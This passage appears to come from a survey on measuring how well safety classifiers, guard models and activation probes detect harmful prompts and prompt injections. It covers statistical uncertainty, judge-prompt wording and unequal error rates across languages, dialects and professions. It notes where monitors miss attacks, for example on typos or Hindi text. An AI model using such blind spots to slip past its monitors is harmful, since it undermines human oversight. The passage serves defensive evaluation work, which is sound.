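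Evaluators' settings can affect results as much as the targets do. When Young gave ShieldGemma 2B seven different prompt templates, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The lowest score would have moved it from fourth to eighth in the overall ranking. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point.

Many changes in rank occur between methods that had similar scores to begin with. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 chat models by how often they gave unsafe answers under different evaluation conditions. The safest model was always among the three with the fewest unsafe answers, while one in the middle of the ranking moved by nine positions. For classifiers, Kramár and colleagues found that the error bars on their probes for Gemini were too large to recommend a single design.

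### Choosing a summary for the decision

The right summary depends on what someone will do with the result:

| Decision | Most useful summary |
|---|---|
| Choose a classifier for one service | Scores on the target most like that service's traffic |
| Choose a default for many unknown services | Equal-weight mean, with the number of clear wins and losses |
| Protect against attackers who can pick the type of attack | Worst-pair score at a fixed false positive rate |
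| Decide whether to rerun a comparison on a new target | Tau and regret between existing targets |
| Decide whether to combine two classifiers | Scores by type of attack |

An average weighted by dataset size is poorly suited to any of these decisions unless the sizes happen to match the operator's traffic. BIPIA has 15,000 prompts in Fomin's collection because Fomin included three kinds of material from it, not because services receive that many injections.

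The worst-pair score is the natural choice when a classifier faces an attacker, who will look for the type of prompt it misses. But the score depends on a single dataset, and adding more datasets can lower it but never raise it. If that dataset has faulty labels or a different definition of harm, the score reflects those problems. In Fomin's comparison, the neural network's worst-pair score is two points higher than the linear probe's, a difference of eight of the 400 prompts in HarmBench.

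If different classifiers are clearly better on different types of attack, an operator may have reason not to choose just one. Llama Guard was much better on plain harmful requests, while the linear probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and injections. Blocking every prompt that either one flags would catch at least as many attacks of each type as the better classifier alone. It would also raise more false alarms, flagging between 3% and 6% of benign prompts, depending on how often the two flag the same ones.

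## How much of a result is chance

On HarmBench, the neural network caught only eight more prompts than Fomin's linear probe. Another 400 similar prompts, or another random start for the network's training, might have put the probe ahead. An interval reported with a score covers only what the evaluator allowed to vary.

### Five sources of variation

| Source | What to repeat | Published example |
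|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Scoring, on new or resampled prompts from the target | Fomin's interval for pooled AUROC |
| Training prompts | Training, on new samples from the source | DeBERTa's standard deviation of 37 points over three training samples |
| Random seed | Training, on the same prompts with other seeds | DistilBERT's standard deviation of about 20 points over five seeds, on benign legal texts |
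| Wording given to a judge model | Judging, with other instructions | Fomin's four instructions |
| Choice of datasets | The whole experiment, on other datasets | David and Fomin's standard error over nine datasets |

Variation from the choice of test prompts is the easiest to measure, because the evaluator doesn't have to retrain anything. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The linear probe's recall of 42.8% on 400 HarmBench prompts therefore has a margin of 4.8 percentage points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where the margin shrinks almost to zero. *Membrane* (2026), a study of a defence for AI agents, instead uses Wilson intervals, which remain reliable there. If a guard lets through none of 320 harmful prompts, the Wilson interval for its miss rate still extends up to 1.2%.

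Evaluators often use the bootstrap to estimate how much an AUROC depends on chance. Tsatsos drew 1,000 sets of prompts at random from 2,474 scored prompts in OR-Bench and Alpaca, with replacement, so a prompt could appear in a set more than once or not at all. Tsatsos then computed AUROC on each set, discarded the 25 lowest and 25 highest values, and reported the range of the rest. Because the probe stayed the same throughout, this interval shows how much its score would change with other test prompts, but not how a probe trained on prompts other than the 450 in XSTest would have done.

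Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, distinguish the error of one trained classifier, which a held-out test estimates, from a training method's average error over different training sets. Someone choosing a training method wants the average, and estimating it requires training more than once.

### One mean and four intervals

Fomin's linear probe had a recall of 90.8% on AdvBench, 42.8% on HarmBench, 98.9% on InjecAgent, 71.4% on LLMail, 79.4% on Mosscap and 55.8% on Yanismiraoui. These six all-harmful datasets together hold 23,120 prompts. How precisely the results measure the probe's recall depends on the question:

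| Question | What varies | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of prompts would it catch in this same mixture? | Prompts | 75.4% | 74.8–76.0% |
| What is its average over these six datasets? | Prompts within each dataset | 73.2% | 72.1–74.2% |
| What is its average over datasets like these? | Datasets | 73.2% | 51–95% |
| How would it do on one more dataset like these? | Datasets | 73.2% | 14–100% |

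The top row treats all 23,120 prompts as independent, which gives a margin of about 0.6 points. LLMail and Mosscap supply 87% of those prompts, so the figure mostly describes those two datasets. The row below weights the datasets equally, and the margin grows to 1.1 points because HarmBench, with only 400 prompts, counts as much as Mosscap.

The sample for the third row is six numbers with a standard deviation of 21.2 points, so the standard error of their mean is 21.2/√6 = 8.6 points. With six values, the 95% margin is 2.57 standard errors, or 22 points. A single new dataset can also lie far from the average, so the last interval is wide and excludes almost no possible values.

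Adding prompts from the same six datasets would barely narrow the margin in the third row, because chance in the choice of prompts accounts for about 0.4% of the variance between the six recalls. The rest comes from real differences between datasets. An evaluator would need about 70 all-harmful datasets with a similar spread in recall to bring the margin down to 5 points.

The interval from 51% to 95% is rough. It assumes that the recalls roughly follow a bell curve and that the six datasets are a random sample of those an operator might meet. The datasets are not a random sample. AdvBench and HarmBench also resemble each other, so the six provide somewhat less information than six independent datasets would.

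Fomin reports a pooled AUROC of 0.912 with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The interval comes from DeLong's method, which uses the ranks of the scores to estimate how much AUROC would vary with new prompts. It applies to the same classifiers and the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, as in the table's top row. The interval is correct for that case, but a reader could easily mistake it for the likely range on an unfamiliar dataset, even though AUROC within single datasets went as low as 0.655.

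Another of Fomin's intervals is narrow for a similar reason. Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets lowered the probe's accuracy by 1.75 points. As a control, Fomin removed 16 random directions, repeated this ten times, and found an average change of −0.02 points. The 95% interval for the gap between the two is 1.63 to 1.78 points. The repetitions vary the random directions but not the datasets, although the effect of the targeted removal differed widely between datasets. The interval is good evidence that the chosen directions matter more than random ones in this collection, but it gives little idea of what removing them would do in another.

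### Scores that share data

The usual formula for the standard error of a mean assumes that the scores come from separate experiments, but leave-one-out scores do not. Any two of Fomin's 17 classifiers share 15 of their 16 training datasets, so a large batch of wrong labels in one dataset would affect every classifier except the one trained without that dataset.

Tsatsos acknowledges this problem in the XSTest results, which average over eight folds. Any two folds share six of their seven training groups. When Tsatsos moved a probe from Llama-3.1-8B to a model distilled from it, AUROC changed by −0.011, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.012. Tsatsos calls such intervals "nominal" and says they are too narrow by an unknown amount. Tsatsos relies instead on agreement between four model families and on the separate OR-Bench test.

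The amount is unknown for a mathematical reason, which Bengio and Grandvalet proved. Suppose cross-validation splits *n* prompts into blocks of *m* and tests each block with a classifier trained on the others. The variance of the average error is

Var = (1/*n*) × σ² + ((*m* − 1)/*n*) × ω + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × γ

σ² is the variance of the error on one prompt. ω is the covariance between errors in the same block, which come from the same classifier, and γ is the covariance between errors in different blocks, whose classifiers share training data. With 1,000 prompts in ten blocks, the weights on σ², ω and γ are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. If γ is a thousandth of σ², it adds nearly as much to the variance as σ² does.

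An evaluator can estimate the variance only from products of the errors: each error squared, products within a block and products between blocks. The averages of these products estimate σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the true mean error. To recover the variance, the weights on these averages must add up to 1, as they do in the formula, but to cancel the unknown μ² they must add up to 0. No weights can do both, so no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits doesn't solve this, because the new splits reuse the same data.

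In their simulations, ignoring the covariances could produce an error as large as the variance itself. The theorem covers prompts from a single population, so it does not apply directly when each fold is a different dataset, but the training sets overlap in the same way.

A full matrix of sources and targets adds another kind of overlap. Ten datasets give 90 ordered pairs, and each dataset appears in 18 of them, nine times as the source and nine times as the target. A simple model splits the score for source *s* and target *t* into parts:

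score(*s*, *t*) = μ + *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *e*ₛₜ

In this model μ is the overall mean, *a*ₛ is how much better or worse source *s* is than the average source, *b*ₜ is how much easier or harder target *t* is, and *e*ₛₜ is whatever remains. If a dataset's value as a source is unrelated to its difficulty as a target, the variance of the mean over all pairs of *K* datasets is

σ*ₐ*²/*K* + σ*ᵦ*²/*K* + σ*ₑ*²/(*K*(*K* − 1))

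where σ*ₐ*, σ*ᵦ* and σ*ₑ* are the standard deviations of the source effects, the target effects and the remainder. Suppose these are 5, 10 and 5 points. With ten datasets, the standard error is √(2.5 + 10 + 0.3) = 3.6 points. Treating the 90 scores as independent would give √(150/90) = 1.3 points. In this example, the 90 pairs carry about as much information on the mean as 12 independent scores.

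The remaining variation combines a real fit between a particular source and target with noise from prompts and seeds. Separating them requires several runs per combination. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this to study how quickly a monitor detects that the prompts have changed, with 800 runs covering four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 seeds. Particular combinations of classifier and shift explained 18.6% of the variance in detection delay when Leong dropped the runs without a valid alarm, but only 2% to 3% in an analysis that accounted for them, so the size of such an effect can be uncertain even in a well-balanced experiment.

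Resampling whole datasets requires no model of source and target effects. For a matrix, the evaluator draws ten datasets with replacement, then averages the scores between them, leaving out any score whose source and target are the same dataset. Repeating this many times gives an interval that accounts for scores sharing a dataset. The interval is too narrow when there are few datasets. For Fomin's six recalls, it is roughly 57% to 88%, compared with 51% to 95% from the formula.

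Mishra and colleagues had the same problem with pairs of models. Their measure Π compares two models at a time to show whether a monitor follows its own model's refusals, and 13 models give 78 pairs. They resampled the prompts 500 times, recomputing all 78 pairs each time. For Latent Guard just before the reply, the median Π was 0.23, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.25. This resampling accounts for the shared prompts but treats the 13 models as fixed. They gave no p-value for a correlation between two properties of 38 ways of reading activations, because many of the 38 share training data and formulas.

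### Comparing two methods on a few datasets

Two methods tested on the same datasets should be compared dataset by dataset. With no added text, David and Fomin's Llama probe had a mean AUROC of 89.7 over nine datasets. With the malicious-or-benign instruction it had 93.6. These are the changes in points:

| Deepset | HarmBench | Yanismiraoui | WildJailbreak | Qualifire | AdvBench | Mosscap | SafeGuard | Jayavibhav |
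|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10.9 | +10.2 | +4.8 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.6 | −1.9 |

The mean change is 3.8 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 7.1. This interval is based on pairing the two versions' scores on each dataset, which removes the variation that comes from some datasets being harder than others for both versions. If an evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of nine scores as coming from different datasets, the interval would run from about −2 to +10.

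The sign test uses only the direction of each change. If the instruction made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, would be 20/512, or 0.039. The Wilcoxon test also ranks the changes by size. Here the only loss is the fourth-smallest change, which gives a p-value of 14/512, or 0.027.

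With nine datasets, the smallest two-sided p-value either test can give is about 0.004. Nine changes have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs, and the two most extreme, all positive and all negative, together have a probability of 2/512 = 0.0039. With five datasets the minimum is 0.063, so even five changes in the same direction would not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. David and Fomin tested seven added texts on three models, or 21 combinations. A standard correction for 21 tests would require a p-value below 0.0024, which no result on nine datasets could reach.

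David and Fomin therefore base their claims on all 27 combinations of model and dataset rather than on those separate tests. They report that 22 improved, with a p-value below 0.001. That is correct for a one-sided test, but the two-sided value is 0.0015. The 27 results also aren't independent, because the same nine datasets appear three times. Averaging the three models' changes for each dataset leaves nine results, all positive. The improvement is still statistically significant, with a two-sided p-value of 0.004.

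A small or noisy experiment can produce a large p-value even when two methods differ, so a large p-value is not evidence that they are equally good. To show that the A-or-B instruction does about as well as the malicious-or-benign one, David and Fomin used an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a set limit, in this case 2 points. On Llama, the mean difference is −0.2 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 1.0, which is within the limit.

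Tests that count prompts can produce far smaller p-values. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares classifiers with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that exactly one of two classifiers gets right. On one dataset, only the researchers' classifier was right on 1,962 prompts, and only WildGuard was right on 130, which gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Luck in which prompts were drawn from this dataset is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, but the small p-value doesn't make the result more likely to hold on other datasets. On another dataset in the study, comparing the researchers' classifier with PromptGuard gave a p-value of 0.076.

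Random draws can also overstate the number of independent results. Wu and Wei tested whether their formulas choose a better type of probe than a fixed rule does. They drew 200 combinations of model and number of labels, and the two methods differed in 92. The formulas did better in 60 of these (p = 0.005). Many of the draws involve the same model with different numbers of labels, so the evidence is weaker than 92 independent trials would provide.

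### How many seeds

The weights of Fomin's logistic regression depend on the training prompts but not on the random seed. Those of neural networks and fine-tuned guard models depend on both.

Three seeds is a common choice. Wu and Wei used three for every combination of settings, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which trains on WildGuardMix and tests on it and seven other datasets, averages over three. Three runs can reveal severe instability, but they measure its size poorly. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the value calculated from three runs. With five runs, the range is 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated value.

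Papers often print a "±" without explaining it. If three scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the standard error of their mean is 0.6 and the 95% margin of error is 2.5, so a paper could report the same results with ±1.0, ±0.6 or ±2.5.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that estimate how reliable a language model's answers are, and finds that results vary more between seeds as the test data differs more from the training data. For one probe tested on a different task from its training task, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 for the average over three datasets, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The paper's main results use one seed, which is easier to defend for the averages than for a single dataset.

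More seeds don't make up for too few prompts. *Membrane* tests three seeds on the same 320 harmful prompts, so it reports the variation between seeds separately from the Wilson intervals. Treating the 960 verdicts as independent would lower the upper limit for an observed miss rate of zero from 1.2% to 0.4%, even though they still come from only 320 prompts.

The same probe can give slightly different scores on the same prompt when the underlying model's arithmetic differs from run to run. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies this variation using a single seed, so its results do not include differences between seeds.

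### The wording given to a judge

For a prompted judge, the instructions are a further source of variation. Fomin tried all four instructions on the same 10,054 prompts, a mixture of benign texts and indirect injections (those hidden in external material):

| Instruction | Injections flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
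| Question with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With this many prompts, sampling chance explains only a point or two of the differences. Some of the differences reflect a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. For example, the security analyst instruction makes the judge flag nearly everything, including 91.1% of benign emails from BIPIA. But the question that names indirect injection produces both fewer missed attacks and fewer false alarms than the plain question. Fomin's main comparison of judges and probes used the plain question, which had the lowest detection rate. With three worked examples, the judge still detected fewer attacks than the probe at a false positive rate of 3.5% (46.0% versus 68.2%). A fifth instruction, to reason step by step, produced no usable verdicts on the attacks because the replies ran out of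 space.

These instructions differ in content, so the spread isn't all due to phrasing. Zhang isolated the effect of phrasing, but for a judge that reads chat models' answers to HarmBench requests, not the requests themselves. Among instructions with the same structure and definition of harm, rewording alone changed the share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful by up to 20.1 points. Across all 12 instructions, the share ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of this variation came from copyright requests, where the share changed by 39.6 points. It changed by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. A judge of requests that leaves copyright out may therefore be more stable. Zhang's intervals account for the choice of requests but not for variation in the chat models' answers, because each model answered each request only once.

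Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured how much the score for a single input changes when the prompt is reworded. They asked seven models that read images and text whether each input was unsafe, using 15 wordings that kept the task and the labels the same. On average, the probability of "unsafe" for one input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. The same input could easily fall on either side of a 0.5 threshold because of the wording alone.

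Averaging the probabilities from all 15 wordings gave a lower log-loss than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaging three achieved 60% of the typical improvement. When one wording was instead chosen and calibrated on labelled examples from one benchmark, it beat a similarly calibrated average on new examples from that benchmark for all seven models. On the other benchmark, the calibrated average did better for six of the seven. A wording can therefore be partly fitted to the benchmark it was chosen on, and an evaluator who chooses it using labels from the test benchmark will report too good a score.

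### What recent papers report

| Study | Variation it reports |
|---|---|
| Fomin | Interval over prompts for pooled AUROC; no intervals for accuracy on each dataset |
| David and Fomin | Standard error, sign tests and Wilcoxon tests over datasets |
| Tsatsos | Interval over eight overlapping folds; bootstrap over prompts |
| Mishra and colleagues | Bootstrap over prompts, with results for each of 15 models |
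| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Mean of three seeds; paired bootstrap over prompts |
| *Membrane* | Wilson intervals over prompts; standard deviation over three seeds |
| *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* | Bootstrap and McNemar's tests over prompts |
| *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* | One seed for the main results; a check with five |

Most of these studies resample prompts, which takes few resources and gives the narrowest intervals. David and Fomin's is the only study in the table that mainly uses datasets as the unit of analysis, although Fomin also uses a sign test over 16 datasets to compare holding out single datasets with holding out whole categories.

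A single claim of significance covering several datasets is hard to interpret. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* calls F1 improvements of at least 0.5 points statistically significant. On the 450 prompts of XSTest, half a point is about two prompts, far too few to rule out chance. The claim may be true of the average over all eight datasets, but readers can't assume it holds for each one.

### A short reporting standard

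A study of transfer to new datasets should report:

1. For each target, the score, the numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and an interval over prompts.
2. For an average over datasets, the number of datasets, the lowest score, and an interval that treats each dataset as one observation.
3. For classifiers whose training involves chance, the results of at least five seeds, separate from the interval over prompts.
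4. For prompted judges, the full instructions, the range of results over several wordings, and the data used to choose between them.
5. For a comparison of two methods, the paired difference on every dataset, the number of tests run, and whether the p-values are one-sided or two-sided.
6. For every "±", whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% margin, and what the evaluator repeated to obtain it.

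## Prompts from different groups of users

The protocols described so far treat each dataset as a single population, but users of an AI service differ in language, dialect, profession and how carefully they type. A classifier may block harmless requests from some groups of users far more often than from others. Measuring these differences in blocking requires knowing who wrote each prompt, which few public datasets record.

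Many of the prompts don't come from ordinary users. Researchers wrote XSTest, and a language model wrote most of AdvBench. Mosscap and LLMail come from public contests in which players tried to trick an AI system. A high score on such prompts doesn't show how a classifier handles a nurse's question about overdoses or a prompt from a student writing in a second language.

### What logs of real conversations add

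ToxicChat is closer to real use, because people typed its prompts into a working chatbot. Guard models tend to score lower on it than on prompts written by researchers. Choi and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 98.9% on HarmBench and 53.7% on ToxicChat. Part of that gap arises because a much smaller share of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, which lowers F1. ToxicChat also doesn't record users' first language, age or job, and people who tried an early public chatbot demo may not resemble, for example, a bank's customers.

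WildChat's developers gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to use their data. The resulting log contains about a million queries from April 2023 to May 2024. According to Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, the log includes the time of each query and the user's IP address, which gives a rough location. An IP address doesn't reliably identify a person, because a family can share one and a traveller can use several. It also doesn't show a user's dialect or profession.

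Harm labels are another problem. Choi and colleagues drew training prompts from WildChat and used labels from OpenAI's automatic moderation service to balance harmful and benign prompts. An evaluator who treated such labels as correct could not detect unfairness in the service. If the service wrongly flagged one group's prompts, that group would appear to send more harmful requests.

### What an overall false positive rate hides

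Suppose a service receives a million benign requests, 10% of them from one group of users. The classifier flags 5% of that group's requests and 1% of everyone else's:

100,000 × 0.05 + 900,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 + 9,000 = 14,000 false alarms

The overall false positive rate is 1.4%, but it is about 5% for one group of users and 1% for everyone else. That group sends 10% of the benign requests and receives 36% of the false positives.

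To find such a difference, an evaluator needs enough benign prompts from each group. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,500 prompts per group. A random sample of 1,500 benign requests to this service would include only about 150 from the smaller group, so the evaluator has to sample each group separately. Detecting that one group is worse off takes fewer prompts. With roughly 300 from each group, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 1%.

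These figures apply to independent prompts, but one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Suppose 150 people write ten prompts each, and the classifier's errors on two prompts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, so the evaluator needs about 2,900 prompts instead of 1,500 for the same precision.

### Language and culture

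Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some were harmless but looked like hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. A system that relies on alarming words will flag the harmless sentences, which silences speakers of the language, and miss the hateful ones, which leaves those speakers unprotected.

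These are the error rates of the two largest guard models in six of the languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
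| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also flagged few harmless Hindi sentences, because they recognised little Hindi text of either kind. Comparing only false alarms would make Hindi speakers look better treated than anyone else, so a report on fairness between languages needs to include both error rates.

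A larger model helped little in Arabic and Hindi, two languages where the smaller model did poorly. Between the 0.6-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, average AUROC across nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to chance. The sentences were readable, since native speakers who had labelled them averaged 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, with both kinds of sentence weighted equally.

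Observed error rates differ between languages by chance, even when a system's true error rate is the same in all of them. In a simulation of ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates averaged 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases per language, it still averaged 4.6. The usual bootstrap doesn't correct for this, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the interval never includes a true gap of zero. Sabadin and colleagues instead shuffle the results between languages many times and compare the observed gap with the gaps that shuffling produces. They keep sentences from the same template together because those sentences are not independent.

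That test weakens their conclusion that Arabic is the language in which PolyGuard most often flags harmless sentences and, leaving Hindi aside, most often misses hate. The difference in misses is larger than chance would explain. But the gap in false alarms between Arabic and Hindi is 12.3 points, and shuffling produces an average gap of 12.6. The evidence shows that PolyGuard misses more hate in Arabic, but not that it flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in other languages.

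The sentences are also statements, not requests to a chatbot, and developers didn't build the guard models to moderate hate speech. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the victim may speak another language. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops the kind of moderation systems the paper argues for, although they tested none of its products.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found almost no language gap. They trained probes on conversations about biological weapons, either in English only or in many languages with the same total number of examples. On the non-English test conversations, the English-only probes reached an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.997 and the multilingual ones 0.997 to 0.998. The task was easier than telling hate from its look-alikes, since most of the benign conversations were ordinary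 ones from WildChat. The researchers also combined all non-English languages into one score, which could hide a poor result for a rarely used language.

Users can also write perfect English about something that only people in their own country would recognise as harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from the language of the prompt. It covers Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and every prompt has an English version. The general prompts come from existing English datasets, and fluent speakers corrected their machine translations. Native speakers wrote a second set about local topics. A third set contains requests for content that encourages people to break local taboos.

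The researchers tested 20 models and four commercial services. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which runs from 0 to 100. Random guessing scores about the percentage of prompts that are harmful. Switching from English to the local language lowered the average score by 5 to 6 points on all three sets, with the worst results in Tamil and Burmese. Scores fell much more on the taboo prompts, to about 36 points below those on the general prompts, in both English and the local languages.

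Some of those 36 points have causes other than missing cultural knowledge. Four local annotators labelled each taboo prompt and often disagreed, for instance about criticism of the Thai royal family. Tasawong and colleagues marked prompts without a clear majority as sensitive and counted them as safe. This reduces the share of harmful prompts in the set, which lowers the score for random guessing and probably the guards' scores too. The three guards that the researchers examined more closely usually scored sensitive prompts as clearly safe or clearly harmful rather than in between.

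Gemma-SEA-LION, which was trained on a lot of text from the region, scored 7.3 points higher on the local-language taboo prompts when it was instructed to consider the country's norms. Llama 3.3 scored 2.7 points lower with the same instruction and GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower, presumably because an instruction can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

### Dialect

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how filters for image generators respond to five dialects of English. They had GPT-5.4 reword 2,216 harmful and 2,400 benign prompts from Standard American English into each dialect. One of the filters, NSFW-T, is a small language model fine-tuned to recognise unsuitable image prompts.

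Dialect might raise the false positive rate just because the filter has seen little text like it. As a control, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a text-embedding model rated the changes as large as those from the dialect. If unfamiliar text were the cause, these typos should have raised the rate as well:

| Variety of English | Benign prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Change from the standard (points) | Change with matched typos (points) |
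|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | – | – |
| African American | 32.4% | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| Chicano | 43.8% | +28.2 | −0.1 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Indian | 15.7% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | −7.5 | −0.1 |

Typos made almost no difference, so NSFW-T evidently responds to something specific in the wording of some dialects. The direction of the effect varies by dialect, since NSFW-T flagged fewer benign prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English.

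OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, flagged almost no benign prompts in any variety but caught fewer harmful ones in dialect. Its detection rate fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, from a base of 30.0%. Typos alone lowered detection by 2.8 points, so unfamiliar text accounts for more than half of that drop. For a third filter, LatentGuard (not the activation monitor of almost the same name), the paper counts a higher detection rate on harmful dialect prompts as over-flagging. The higher rate shows that dialect affects the score, but catching more harmful prompts is not an error in itself.

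Native speakers neither wrote nor checked the dialect prompts. The researchers had another model translate them back into standard English and found that the meaning and toxicity had hardly changed. But in another check, the benign Chicano English prompts had an average embedding similarity of only 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different standard prompts from the same category. Chicano English, the dialect with the largest increase in false alarms, also had the benign prompts least similar to their originals. The embedding model may handle dialect badly, so native speakers would have to check whether the prompts kept their meaning.

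All of these prompts describe pictures, often with lists of camera settings, so the rates may not carry over to chat. For other text, Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled "offensive". People who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias was already in the human labels. A comparable test of chat classifiers would have native speakers rewrite benign requests in their own dialect, and would then compare the false positive rates on the original and rewritten requests.

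A small amount of dialect training data may bring a classifier's false positive rates for dialects close to its rate for standard English. When Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on standard English alone, the false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, about 40 prompts in all, the difference fell to 0.1 points. But the test was easy. The harmful and benign prompts came from different collections, so a model could score well by recognising the collection, and the test prompts came from the same translation process as the training prompts.

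### Professional vocabulary

ExpGuard's test set has 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law. These are some guard models' F1 scores on its prompts:

| Guard model | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| ExpGuard | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |

ExpGuard's lead comes mostly from training on prompts produced by the same process as the test prompts. When Choi and colleagues left those prompts out of the training data, ExpGuard's overall F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's 84.4%.

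The scores measure how classifiers handle technical vocabulary more than how they handle requests from real professionals. GPT-4o wrote the specialist prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, and people with experience in the field checked only the financial items. Some labels are also debatable. One training example labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which is not always illegal, according to the accompanying explanation. Choi and colleagues built the test set mainly to find harmful prompts that classifiers miss, but a doctor or lawyer using a chatbot at work is more likely to have a harmless request flagged.

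To study false alarms, He and colleagues had Claude put 64 terms associated with biological weapons into innocent settings such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. They kept the 448 prompts that a second Claude model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model had a lower AUROC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests.

Their chemistry experiment shows how much depends on which benign prompts stand in for legitimate users. The harmful prompts were the same throughout, from attempts to get help with chemical weapons, while the benign prompts came from several sources. The measure is a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest:

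| Benign prompts | Score of He and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| School and college science exams | 99.9 |
| Other topics, from real users | 87.6 |
| Very difficult science questions | 81.2 |
| Chemistry, from real users | 68.0 |

The probe distinguished attacks from exam questions almost perfectly, but had much more trouble distinguishing them from real users' harmless chemistry questions. An evaluator who used exam questions to represent chemists would therefore overestimate how well the probe works.

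The researchers designed the probe in the table to reduce such errors. It scores short stretches of text and averages the eight highest scores, so a single alarming word can't determine the result. On real users' chemistry questions, it improved on an earlier design by only about four points. He and colleagues acknowledge that long technical conversations between specialists still cause false alarms.

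### Ordinary typing errors

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) simulated hasty typing by changing an average of 3.3 characters per message, with typos in the last word and an earlier one, a misplaced capital and the wrong final punctuation. A probe that reads only the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, but 85.4% when the messages contained these errors. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, and a new threshold couldn't restore the original detection rate.

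The cause is which part of the message the probe reads. A typo changes the activations sharply at the affected token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point. Their advantage was less consistent when every second word had a typo. An attention probe then lost 3.8 points and the single-token probe lost 6.9, but a small neural network that averaged its outputs over all tokens lost 16.8.

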